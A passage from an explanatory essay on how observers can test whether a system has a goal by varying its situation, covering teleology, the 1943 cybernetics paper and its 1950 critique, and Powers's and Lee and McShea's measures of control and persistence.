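# Testing whether a system has a goal by varying its situation

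## What are goals, functions and mechanisms?

Goal-directed behaviour tends to bring about or preserve a particular outcome, and changes with the circumstances so that the outcome still comes about. People, animals, organs and some machines show it. One problem in teleology, the branch of philosophy that studies ends and purposes, is how an observer can tell whether a thing has a goal without looking inside it. The observer can test for a suspected goal by changing the thing's situation and seeing whether its behaviour adjusts so as to still reach that goal. Philosophers and biologists developed the ideas behind this kind of test mainly in the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers were building weapons and controls that corrected their own course.

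### Four terms

A *system* is the thing under study, marked off from its surroundings, such as an animal, a machine, or an organ together with whatever regulates it. The observer chooses where to draw the boundary, and this affects what the system can do. A thermostat and a boiler together can keep a room warm, for example, but the thermostat alone can't. *Teleology* (Tugby, 2024), a book on the metaphysics of purpose, uses the term only for concrete things whose parts act on one another. Not every such system has a goal. It is hard to say, for instance, what the goal of the solar system could be.

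A *goal* is an end state that a system's behaviour serves to reach or maintain, whether or not the system has a mind. A homing torpedo travels until it reaches its target, while a thermostat continually keeps a room near a set temperature.

A *function* is what a part or an activity is for within a system. Many thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, two metals bonded together, and the strip's function is to gauge the temperature. The function of the torpedo's sensor is to detect the target, and the function of the heart is to pump blood.

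A *mechanism* consists of the internal parts and interactions that produce the behaviour. The two metals in the strip expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends and breaks the circuit that runs the boiler. In the heart, muscle contracts in sequence and valves stop the blood from flowing back. Knowing a system's function is not enough to identify its mechanism. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) points out that an artificial pump can also keep a patient's blood moving, so the fact that blood circulates does not show that a heart is pumping it.

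Something can have a function without having a goal. A coat peg has a function because people use it for their own ends, but as Tugby observes, the peg is too simple to pursue anything itself. If the coat falls off, the peg does nothing to put it back. Okasha (2022) makes the same point about a stag's antlers in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, where he says it makes sense to ask what the antlers are for but not what their goal is.

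A system can also have a goal that serves nothing further. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of a mammal's kidneys and muscles, which together hold the water content of its blood at about 90%. Holding it there is a goal of that small system, and it also helps to keep the animal alive. Many biologists take survival, and perhaps reproduction, to be the goal of the whole animal. The animal's survival need not serve anything further, because the animal need not belong to a larger system with a goal of its own.

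When an activity has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial lamps can establish this. The function is some benefit that accompanies the right level of light. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either view, an experimenter could use a lamp to find the goal without learning the function.

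### Three theories of function

Philosophers disagree about what gives a part its function. According to the *selected-effects* theory, a part's function is what its ancestors did that helps explain why the part exists today. Hearts exist now because animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more descendants. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) stresses that a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it has the same history as a healthy one.

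In Cummins's *causal-role* theory, a part's function is the capacity that helps explain how the containing system does something, regardless of the part's history. The heart's function is to pump, for example, because its pumping helps explain how the circulation carries food and oxygen. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity of the system the investigator wants to explain.

According to the *goal-contribution* theory, a part's function is what it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that every statement about a function presupposes a system with a goal. In Christopher Boorse's general version, a thing performs a function at a given time if what it is doing then contributes causally to the goal of some goal-directed system.

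In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini imagine a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The trait helps the bacterium at once, but under the selected-effects theory it has no function, because natural selection has not yet had time to act on it. The causal-role theory has the opposite problem of counting too many effects as functions. Neurons transmit signals and also give off heat, and if any causal role counts, there is no obvious reason to call signalling a function but not heating. Cummins has a partial answer. He thinks it is useful to talk of functions only when a complex organisation of simpler capacities contributes substantially to the explanation, but he admits that this is a matter of degree.

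The goal-contribution theory handles both cases, but it can count the new trait as functional and the waste heat as a by-product only if there is some independent way of saying what the goals are. Dong and Piccinini list the goals of living things: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. That list may be enough for a bacterium, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar machine, or with an organ whose contribution to survival nobody has yet worked out. Tugby, who defends the theory, recognizes that it would leave investigators reasoning in a circle if goals could be known only through functions.

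### Persistence and plasticity

Two features of behaviour can suggest that a system has a goal, even to someone who knows nothing about its mechanism. *Persistence* is the tendency to get back on course for a goal after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach a goal from different starting points or by different routes. Nagel later built both into a formal definition of a goal-directed system. The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell collected many examples of them in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), a chapter first published in a 1945 book.

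For persistence, he describes a pair of sparrows that nested in the roof gutter of his house. Each time the nest was swept away, the birds built another in the same place. For plasticity, he describes the eye of the newt. If an adult newt loses its lens, pigmented cells at the upper edge of the iris multiply, lose their colour and turn into a normal, transparent lens. An embryo forms the same structure from tissue other than the iris, and through different early steps.

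Russell did not infer conscious purpose from either case, noting that persistence can be quite stereotyped and unintelligent. But he thought that only living things strive in this way. Two years before his book came out, three researchers in Massachusetts had put certain machines in the same class as animals.

### The programme of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed studying any object through its inputs and outputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object. The investigator examines the outputs and how they relate to the inputs, and ignores the object's internal organisation. The same analysis therefore applies to a cat and a torpedo, although their insides have almost nothing in common.

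Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast their "behavioristic" method with a "functional" one, which studies an object's internal structure and organisation. The word "functional" can mislead a modern reader, because here it refers to the study of mechanisms, not of what parts are for.

They then classify behaviour as active or passive. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone behaves passively, since all the energy of its flight comes from the throw. Active behaviour counts as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise as random. They define the goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. This definition suits a torpedo closing on a ship better than a thermostat, which holds temperature steady and has no final state to reach.

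Most machines are not purposeful. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is, because finding the target is part of how it works. A clock serves its designer's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any particular final condition. The makers of a roulette wheel want it to favour no outcome at all. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but a person can also fire it at random, and nothing in its mechanism guides the bullet to a target. Like the coat peg, the clock and the gun have functions for the people who use them but no goals of their own. This classification is open to dispute. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr wanted to count the workings of a clock as goal-directed.

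Unlike the clock, the torpedo has *negative feedback*, which means that the gap between its present state and its goal controls its behaviour so as to shrink the gap. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the two-degree gap switches the boiler on, the room warms, and the boiler goes off at 20 °C. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the input instead of correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since signals from the goal have to guide it at some time. They keep the word "teleological" for behaviour that such signals correct while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is too quick for that, so they class it as purposeful but not teleological. None of this requires a future event to act on the present, because the error that steers the torpedo is its current one.

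A machine guided by feedback can overshoot its goal, correct too strongly and overshoot further on the other side, with the swings widening until it misses altogether. The three men saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches, and the water spills. The men conjectured from this likeness that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They were inferring the function of an internal part from outward behaviour, but this required already knowing where the hand was meant to go. In this case they knew because the experimenter had asked the patient to drink.

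That dependence points to the programme's main weakness. The phrase "may be interpreted" leaves open who interprets and on what evidence. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". It gives an investigator no procedure for deciding doubtful cases. They keep the concept of purpose because they find it useful, and they support it with the example of voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses the end, and the right muscles contract without being chosen separately. This is a fair account of lifting a glass, but it relies on what people know from within about their own actions, which the method was supposed to do without.

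The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950 for its treatment of vagueness, among many other things. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in it. Their reply also describes a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a later history of feedback devices, reproduces this thought experiment.

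Explicitly cybernetic theories of purpose in biology have since fallen out of favour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026). Those theories were meant to explain what it is to have a goal, not how an observer can tell that a system has one. Mayr thought that an inner programme, above all a genetic one, makes a process goal-directed. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the programme, so people's judgements about goals, which he considered reliable, must rest on behaviour. Okasha replies that Nagel has confused what makes something a goal with how anyone can tell that it is one. Mayr could be right about what a goal is even if behaviour is the usual evidence for it.

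Two machines in the 1943 paper illustrate the evidence needed. One steers toward a target by the light the target gives off. The other cannot sense light, and someone has set it to run into the target. As long as the target stays still, both machines hit it, and a spectator cannot tell them apart. If the target moves, only the light-seeking machine turns to follow, so the spectator learns something about that machine's goal without opening its casing. The value of such tests depends on whether an observer can, in general, identify a system's goal from outside before knowing how the system works inside.

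## How does changing a system's situation test for a goal?

If a torpedo's goal is to hit a certain ship, it should turn when the ship turns and return to its course after a wave knocks it aside. A claim about a goal therefore implies how the system would behave in situations it may never have met, and an observer can arrange some of these and watch what happens. According to Tugby, if the behaviour adjusts as predicted, the observer has prima facie evidence of the goal, which stands unless contrary evidence turns up, and can look for confirmation in further tests. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply to Taylor and a 1959 book by the philosopher Morton Beckner for this idea.

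### Why watching is not enough

Suppose a small wheeled machine works in a closed room. A metal plate in the floor charges its battery, and a lamp hangs directly above the plate. Every evening somebody sets the machine down on the same mark by the door, and it rolls across the floor and stops on the plate. It may be seeking the plate, seeking the brightest place in the room, or repeating a fixed series of movements that happens to end there, such as three metres forward, a quarter turn to the left and two metres forward.

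Even a thousand evenings of watching would not show whether the machine is seeking the plate, seeking light or repeating fixed movements. The plate is at the brightest place and the machine always starts from the same mark, so it would reach the plate in all three cases. More evenings would make the observer surer of where the machine will be tomorrow without showing why.

Watching also tends to miss persistence, because often nothing has happened for the system to correct. In a room that stays at 20 °C by itself, a working thermostat and a broken one both do nothing. Nagel's definition of a goal-directed system, as Tugby sets it out, starts with a system in its goal state. A change in one of the system's parts is a "primary variation" if it would take the system out of that state were everything else to stay the same. The system is goal-directed if its other parts then change so that it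 stays in the goal state, returns to it or at least heads back towards it. Changes in the surroundings can play the same role as primary variations. To see the system compensate, an observer has to wait for such a disturbance or cause one. Opening a window in January would test the thermostat because it would cool the room, whereas repainting the boiler would leave the temperature unchanged.

Sometimes an accident disturbs the machine, as when a cleaner leaves a bucket in its way or the power fails. Such events are worth recording, but they often change several things at once. When the power fails, the lamp goes out and the plate loses power together, so if the machine wanders about, the observer can't tell which loss caused it. An experimenter can move the lamp and leave the plate alone, separating two things that had always been together in the room.

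### The procedure

The experimenter first decides what the system includes. If somebody next door is steering the wheeled machine by radio, the machine and the operator together may well be seeking the plate, but the machine alone is not, as jamming the radio would show. If there is no such link, the system can be the machine with its battery, motor and sensors, and everything else in the room is part of its surroundings.

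The tester next states the supposed goal as an end state that anyone can recognise without already believing in the goal. "All the wheels are on the plate" meets this requirement, but nobody could check "the machine has got what it was after" without first deciding whether the machine had a goal. If the goal involves an object, the statement has to specify the relation to that object in which the system ends up. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an inner goal, takes up a remark from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply that a mechanism that responds to light may have the goal of seeking the light or of avoiding it. The lamp sends the same signals in both cases, but the mechanism ends up in a different relation to the lamp.

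The experimenter then lists rival explanations, including mundane ones. If the floor slopes down to the plate, a machine with loose wheels will roll there from almost anywhere. A machine that wanders at random, and whose motor cuts out when it touches the plate, will also end up there. No list is complete, and a test can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of.

A change to the situation is a useful test when the rival explanations predict different results. Doubling the brightness of the lamp while it hangs over the plate doesn't help to separate them, because all three of the original explanations predict that the machine will end up where it always does. The experimenter should write down each prediction before the trial, because it is easy to find a goal that fits the result afterwards, such as looking for shelter if the machine stops against a wooden board.

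The table gives the predictions for three perturbations, assuming the machine can detect whatever it seeks from anywhere in the room and can steer around a small obstacle.

| Perturbation | It seeks the plate | It seeks the brightest place | It repeats fixed movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start, one metre to the right of the usual mark and facing the same way | Ends on the plate | Ends on the plate | Ends one metre to the right of the plate |
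| A board across the usual route, too low to block the light | Goes round the board and ends on the plate | Goes round the board and ends on the plate | Runs into the board and misses the plate |
| The lamp hangs two metres away from the plate | Ends on the plate | Ends under the lamp | Ends on the plate |

The new start and the board don't distinguish a plate-seeker from a light-seeker. Moving the lamp does, but it doesn't distinguish a plate-seeker from a machine that repeats fixed movements, since those movements still lead from the old mark to the plate. The experimenter therefore needs to move the lamp and use at least one of the other two changes. Both the start and the lamp can be changed in the same trial, in which case the three explanations predict different resting places. That saves time, but if the machine stops in none of those places, the experimenter won't know which change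 disrupted it.

Each change to the situation needs a control trial with the same handling but without the change itself. For the lamp, the experimenter takes it down and hangs it back in the same place. For the new start, the experimenter carries the machine around and returns it to the old mark. For the board, the experimenter can simply lay it somewhere off the route. If the machine also misses the plate in these trials, the handling probably caused the misses.

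Repeating the test helps rule out luck. A wandering machine could reach the plate from one new start, but it is much less likely to go there fairly directly from twenty, and the experimenter can measure how direct the routes are. However, some systems learn during repeated trials. A machine that has gone to the misplaced lamp five times without getting any charge may stop going, and the sixth trial is then no longer a repeat of the first. The experimenter should record the order of the trials and use several machines of the same make if available.

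A failure is harder to interpret than a success. If the machine runs into the board and stays there, it may be making fixed movements, or it may be seeking the plate but unable to steer around obstacles. The failure is evidence that the machine lacks the goal only if the experimenter has some reason to think it could have got past the board.

### A machine that follows the lamp

Suppose the machine reaches the plate from every new starting point and gets around the board, but goes to the lamp instead of the plate when the lamp moves. According to the table, it seeks the brightest place.

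But it may be seeking the plate and finding it by light. While the lamp hung over the plate, heading for the light led the machine there, and it may have no other way to detect the plate from across the room. The light would then be a cue, something that guides the system towards its goal without being the goal. Moving the lamp would send the machine to the wrong place without changing its goal. The prediction in the table went wrong because it assumed that a plate-seeker could detect the plate itself. Any prediction from a supposed goal also depends on assumptions about what the system can detect and do, so an unexpected result may mean that those assumptions are wrong.

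The experimenter has to watch what the machine does when it reaches the lamp. If it seeks the brightest place, it has reached its goal and should stay there. If it seeks the plate, it has found only bare floor and should carry on, perhaps circling outwards until it finds the plate in a darker part of the room and stops. Russell's rule for living things, that the goal is a terminus of action, applies here. When a wound has healed and the normal density of cells has returned, the cells stop repairing it. A machine that left the lamp, found the plate and stayed there would be hard to explain as a seeker of light.

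If the machine stays under the lamp, the result doesn't settle whether it was seeking the light or the plate. A crude plate-seeker might have no way to search once the light had led it to the wrong place, and would sit on the bare floor until its battery ran down. To test further, the experimenter could charge the battery by cable before putting the machine at its starting point. If it then stays there and heads for the lamp only when the battery is low, a simple attraction to bright places can't be the whole explanation.

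That result would suggest another possible goal, a charged battery, to which the plate is only a means. To check, the experimenter can hang the lamp back over the plate and cut off the plate's current. A machine that seeks the plate should stay there, whereas one that seeks charge should leave if it can search. Testing can continue as long as someone can think of another goal that would lead to different behaviour. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every situation anyone can arrange, testing cannot distinguish them, a problem called underdetermination.

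### What each kind of change can rule out

Reaching the same end from a *new starting place* is evidence that a system, whether animal or machine, isn't just repeating fixed movements. Tugby notes that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite counted different environmental conditions as different starting positions, not just different spots in one environment. On that view, the wheeled machine could start in another room, with the plate on a carpet and a fan blowing. Russell observed that in goal-directed activity the end state is more constant than the method of reaching it. Seeing that contrast requires a record of the routes as well as the endings.

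A *blocked path* can rule out a simple pull towards the end. In 1890, the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card is in the way, the filings press against it and stay there, but if a wall is in the way, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. The experimenter must leave a way past the obstacle that the system could plausibly manage, because otherwise even a system with a goal will get stuck.

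Timing matters when the experimenter uses a *moved target*. A snake can adjust if the frog moves before the strike, but not if it moves during the strike. An experimenter can move the target at different times to find out when signals from it stop guiding the behaviour. Moving the frog only once, during the strike, would wrongly suggest that it played no part in guiding the snake.

Some animals also anticipate. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast the amoeba, which follows the source it reacts to, with the cat, which runs towards where the mouse is going to be. They call the cat's behaviour first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well as the target's. When a mouse doubles back, the cat briefly runs towards a place the mouse will never reach. An observer who expected the cat to head for the mouse's present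 position might conclude that it was after something else. The experimenter's written prediction therefore has to allow for anticipation.

An *outside push* tests for persistence, and can rule out that the system is following a preset course without correcting it. A thrown stone blown sideways by a gust does not return to its old line, while a homing torpedo turns back towards the ship. The push has to be strong enough that the system would miss without a correction. Even then, a return does not prove that the system has a goal, since a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom, and it is disputable whether the ball has a goal.

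With a *removed target*, the experimenter looks for any change in the system's behavior. The 1943 machine that cannot sense light will drive through the empty space exactly as before. If a system slows down, searches or gives up when the target is gone, signals from the target affect what it does. The system may still have the goal after the target is removed, however, because it can keep pursuing something that is no longer there.

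Finally, the experimenter can leave the target and the path alone and *change the value of the end* to the system. Charging the battery by cable did this for the machine, and feeding does it for an animal. Russell mentions that a rat that has eaten its fill of a particular food takes no more of it until it needs more. This change can count against the explanation that the surroundings trigger a habit, since such a habit would take the rat to the food tray whether or not it was hungry. It is also the change most likely to separate a goal from its usual cues and means.

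### The dispute of 1950

All this assumes that outward behaviour can be evidence of a goal. In October 1950, Philosophy of Science published a debate about whether it can, consisting of Taylor's criticism of the 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, and Taylor's rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) justifies examining the 1943 paper closely by quoting Wiener's description of it as the statement of a programme for a large body of experimental work.

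Some of Taylor's objections concern the definitions. The 1943 paper counts any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as behaviour, and Taylor points out that a still object would then be behaving whenever other objects moved around it. He is right about the wording, and an experimenter can make the same mistake by treating any change in distance as something the machine did. If the lamp moves nearer to a machine with a flat battery, the distance between them shrinks even though the machine has done nothing.

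He also imagined a ship that pulls in a torpedo by a wire fixed to its nose. The torpedo follows the ship's turns, comes back into line when pushed aside, and finally hits the ship, so it would pass two of the tests above, the moved target and the outside push. The 1943 classification excludes it because purposeful behaviour has to be active and here the ship supplies the energy, but someone watching from a distance might not see the wire. Blocking the path would help such an observer, since the torpedo would grind against a rock between it and the ship, much as James's filings press against the card. The example is a good reason to use more than one kind of perturbation and to include "something is pulling it" among the rival explanations. It does not show that behaviour can never reveal a goal.

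Taylor's more serious doubt was whether anyone can identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship has also burned its fuel, made a noise and come to a stop. Perhaps people single out the hit as its goal only because they know what torpedoes are for.

According to Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener thought that a machine's goal could clearly differ from what its designer intended. A complex weapon might turn out to kill targets that nobody meant it to kill, and do so with plasticity and persistence. An observer could identify that goal by moving the targets, but would name the wrong goal by relying on the designer's plans. Changing the situation also distinguishes a torpedo's goal of hitting a ship from side effects such as noise and burned fuel. If the ship changes course, the torpedo alters its path in a way that still leads to a hit,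 but it would make noise and burn fuel on any path.

They also held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and they seemed content to call even a magnetic compass goal-directed. This makes a modest test result easier to accept, since it may show only a modest degree of goal-directedness, but it also makes the class of goal-directed systems very wide.

Rózsahegyi gives Taylor's doubt a different form. People build the torpedo and its connection to the target, and the final state first exists as an idea in somebody's head, so any explanation of why the machine has that goal must mention human aims. But Rózsahegyi accepts that human aims are not enough, since a hunting rifle is also a product of them, and only the torpedo works differently when a target is present. An experimenter can find that difference by moving the target. An observer can therefore find out what the torpedo's goal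 is without knowing its history, though Rózsahegyi may well be right about where the goal came from.

After Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose himself, he supplied one in his rejoinder. He called behaviour purposeful when the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will bring it about. He used "desire" and "belief" loosely. Someone who sits down on a chair that then breaks, for instance, counts as having believed it was sound, even without giving it any thought. If a torpedo has no beliefs even in this loose sense, then swerving after ships, however often, cannot show that it has a purpose.

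The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different things. Varying a torpedo's situation can show that its behaviour serves to bring about a hit, but not that the torpedo wants anything. Behaviour of that kind is enough for having a goal in the sense that doesn't require a mind. With people and animals, the same tests may also be evidence of desire. As Taylor remarked, an agent doesn't need to observe his own behaviour to infer his purpose. Other people have to infer it from what he does, including what he says.

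## How can resistance to disturbance and progress towards a goal be measured?

The wheeled machine either reached the plate or missed it, but many systems succeed only partly. A room with a thermostat still cools a little when somebody opens a window, and a torpedo drifts before it corrects its course. To measure how strongly a system resists a disturbance, an experimenter has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The American control theorist William Powers based a test on this comparison. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, instead measure progress by how often a system moves towards a supposed goal and how direct its routes are.

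### Finding a controlled variable

Powers's test looks for a *controlled variable*, a quantity that a system keeps near some value by acting against disturbances. A thermostat and boiler control the temperature of a room. A driver tailing another car controls the distance between the two cars. The value the system aims for is the *reference*, such as 20 °C or thirty metres.

The experimenter guesses which variable the system controls and works out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the disturbance. Suppose that opening a window would cool a room by six degrees if the boiler kept running at a steady rate. If the experimenter opens the window and the room cools by six degrees, nothing is controlling its temperature, and the experimenter has to guess another variable. If it cools by only half a degree, something has opposed the cooling. *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken,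 2014), a psychologist's collection of papers on Powers's ideas, recommends stating the guess as a quantity where possible and trying several disturbances before accepting it.

The experimenter also has to check that the system's own action accounts for the difference. The prediction may have been wrong, and thick stone walls would have kept the room warm anyway. If the experimenter disconnects the thermostat and the room now cools by six degrees, the walls aren't the explanation. Another check is to stop the system from sensing the variable. Powers argued in the computer magazine BYTE (1979) that a system can keep producing the same result amid unpredictable disturbances only if it senses that result and acts to correct it. Wrapping the thermostat in a thick blanket should therefore spoil its control of the room's temperature.

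### The mathematics of resistance

The simplest case needs two equations and five symbols:

- v is the value of the variable that the system may be controlling, such as the height of a cursor on a screen.
- r is the reference.
- d is the disturbance, measured by how far it would move v if the system did nothing.
- o is the system's output, measured by how far it moves v.
- G is the gain, the amount of output the system produces for each unit of error. The error is r − v.

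The variable depends on the output and the disturbance together, while the output depends on the error:

v = o + d

o = G(r − v)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v = G(r − v) + d. Collecting the terms in v gives v(1 + G) = Gr + d, so

v = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Without the disturbance, v would be Gr/(1 + G), so the disturbance moves v by d/(1 + G). A disturbance of 10 moves v by the full 10 if the gain is zero, but only by 10/51, or about 0.2, if the gain is 50. An experimenter can also calculate the gain from how far a variable moves. If it moves by 1 when it would have moved by 10 with zero gain, the gain is 9.

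A system like this never fully cancels the disturbance, because it produces output only when there is some error. With a reference of zero and a gain of 50, a disturbance of 10 leaves an error of about 0.2, which produces an opposing output of about 9.8. The gain can have any value from zero upwards, so resistance is a matter of degree, and the experimenter has to decide how much counts as control.

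These equations describe a system that has had time to settle. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) also works out what happens if the system acts in steps. If a system with a gain of 50 responds at once with its full output to a disturbance of 10, its output is 500, which is far too much, and the next correction would be larger still. The system can avoid this by moving its output only a fraction of the way towards the calculated value at each step. The best fraction here is 1/51, which takes the output straight to 9.8. At twice that fraction, the output swings back and forth without settling. A system with high gain therefore has to respond gradually, as Marken also points out in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. An experimenter who uses only sudden disturbances may miss control that works well against slower ones.

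Powers applied similar reasoning to an animal that has to press a lever several times for each pellet of food. If the animal controls the rate at which food arrives, with a reference of four pellets a minute, and each pellet takes ten presses, it should press forty times a minute. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the animal should slow to thirty presses a minute, and with four free pellets a minute it should stop. The free food counts as a disturbance even though the animal might seem to welcome more food. Powers cites earlier observations that animals do stop pressing when free food arrives at the rate they had been earning it.

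### Experiments with a cursor

Powers tested people in a task where he could measure every quantity in the equations. Each person watched a short bar of light, the cursor, and moved it up and down the screen with a control stick. A computer added a slowly changing random disturbance, so the cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and the disturbance. People could detect the disturbance only by watching the cursor. Powers had first used regular waves as the disturbance, but switched to random ones after a critic suggested that people were memorising the waves.

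In the first experiment, subjects tried to keep the cursor level with a row of dots for about a minute. The cursor typically strayed by about 2% of the full scale, while the stick moved in a near mirror image of the disturbance. Powers estimated from a simulation that the gain was at least 30, enough to reduce the effect of a disturbance to about 3% of what it would otherwise have been. Subjects did just as well when he asked them to hold the cursor at some other height of their choice, which showed that they, and not the apparatus, set the reference.

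The stick's correlation with the disturbance was usually above 0.99 in absolute value, although participants could not see the disturbance. Its correlation with the cursor, which they could see, was usually below 0.1. A researcher looking for the stimulus that best matched the behaviour would have rejected the cursor, even though the disturbance could affect the person only through it. A controlled variable can look irrelevant because it moves so little when control is good.

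A later experiment in the series was closer to the problem of finding an unknown goal. The screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the subject to choose one cursor and hold it steady. Since every movement affected all the cursors, an observer could not tell which one the subject had chosen by watching the hand.

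To find the chosen cursor, Powers compared how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the stick and the disturbance had moved independently, and expressed the result as a stability factor. Zero means the person isn't stabilising the cursor, a negative value means they are, and a positive value means their movements are making it less stable. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. The person could no longer control the chosen cursor when Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering the other three made no difference.

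The next experiment shows how the test can miss a goal. Powers asked people to hold something steady other than the position of a single cursor. Many were baffled at first, but most eventually found something, such as keeping the first and fourth cursors level with each other. Those two cursors then moved up and down together. An experimenter would find no control by testing only the four positions, but would find it at once by testing the difference between the first and fourth. Powers counted sixteen features of the display that a person could hold steady, one at a time, with the same stick.

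Powers also changed how strongly the stick moved the cursor at different points in its range. When the change was mild, most people didn't notice it, and they kept the cursor just as steady by moving the stick differently. The new link between stick and cursor changed how their hand movements related to the disturbance, though the people themselves had not changed. Powers warned that psychologists could easily mistake a fact about the surroundings for a fact about the person. The test can identify what a system controls while revealing little about its mechanism, which is mostly an advantage for an observer who cannot look inside.

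Powers reported typical results for practised subjects, not statistics for a sample, and he generally knew what kind of thing they were trying to do. His experiments are good evidence that the test works when the experimenter's list of possible goals includes the right one. Marken's computer demonstrations check this in a similar way. In one, three cars follow a sports car along a winding road, but only one, chosen at random by the program, adjusts to where the sports car goes. The other two take the same route regardless. All three look like pursuers until the viewer pushes the sports car off its path, and then only the real pursuer stays behind it.

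### A reaction that was also control

Marken later applied the method to a task in which people seem to just react to a signal. A cursor changed between blue and yellow at random times, and the participant quickly moved it to an upper target when it was blue and to a lower one when it was yellow. Marken compared two models of the participant. In the first, the colour directly caused the hand movement about 400 milliseconds later. In the second, the colour set a reference position for the cursor, and the participant moved the mouse to bring the cursor there.

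Each model explained 91% of the variation in the mouse's position, so the data did not favor either one. Marken then added a hidden disturbance to the cursor, and the first model explained only 47% of the variation while the second explained 87%. With the disturbance, a fixed hand movement no longer brought the cursor to the target, so the participant adjusted the movement to compensate.

These percentages come from one-minute trials, so they illustrate the method better than they describe people in general. The first model left out the cursor's position, so its failure counts only against the idea that the participant saw the colour and then ignored the cursor. A more elaborate model of reactions could include the cursor's position, but it would also have to correct errors, which is the feature Marken was trying to detect.

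### When related variables pass together

A variable can pass Powers's test without being the one the system controls. If two variables normally rise and fall together, holding one steady holds the other steady too. An animal pressing a lever for food may be controlling how fast food arrives or how full its stomach is, and free pellets would make it press less often in either case.

The same problem arises with a cursor and a target side by side on a screen. A person who keeps them level may be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of an imaginary line joining them. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target. To find out which the person controls, the experimenter could move the cursor and the target further apart sideways. A vertical error of one centimetre then makes a smaller angle, so somebody who controls the angle should let the cursor stray further.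 But somebody who controls the distance might also do worse, because it is harder to compare the heights of things that are far apart. In such cases, Marken recommends building a computer model for each possible variable and seeing which one behaves more like the person.

One theory of catching was that fielders run so as to keep the ball moving along a straight line in their field of view. Marken describes how Dennis Shaffer and colleagues tested this with Frisbees, which fly much less regularly than balls. Videos of the catches showed that the Frisbee's apparent path was not straight, so the catcher had not been controlling its straightness. Shaffer and colleagues then suggested that the path consists of several straight segments. That may be right, but it is a much weaker claim, since almost any path would fit with enough segments. Others have proposed that the catcher controls the object's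 apparent vertical speed or acceleration.

Sometimes no variable that the observer can measure directly would pass the test. Powers (2003), in *PCT and Engineering Control Theory*, describes a simulation in which many control systems act on the same surroundings. Each system controls a different weighted sum of all the variables there, with weights chosen at random. Every system can hold its own sum near its reference value, but an observer who saw only the separate variables could not tell what any system was controlling. Powers calls this a worst case. It is an extreme version of the two cursors that wandered together, and a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof that a system has no goal.

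### Counting moves towards a goal

The biologists Lee and McShea start with systems that people generally agree are goal-directed and ask how goal-directed they are. They use one measure for persistence and another for plasticity.

To measure persistence, they divide a system's path into moves and call a move good if it brings the system closer to the goal. The formula is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

G here is the number of good moves, not the gain. N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would be good for something moving at random in the same surroundings. If 70 out of 100 moves are good and R is 0.5, persistence is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

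R depends on the system's surroundings. Suppose a system can move in four directions on a grid and the goal lies straight ahead. Only one of the four moves brings it closer, so R is 0.25. If 70 out of 100 moves bring it closer, its persistence is 0.6. In a corner where every possible move leads towards the goal, R is 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Moves made there provide no evidence about the system, because it could not move further from the goal.

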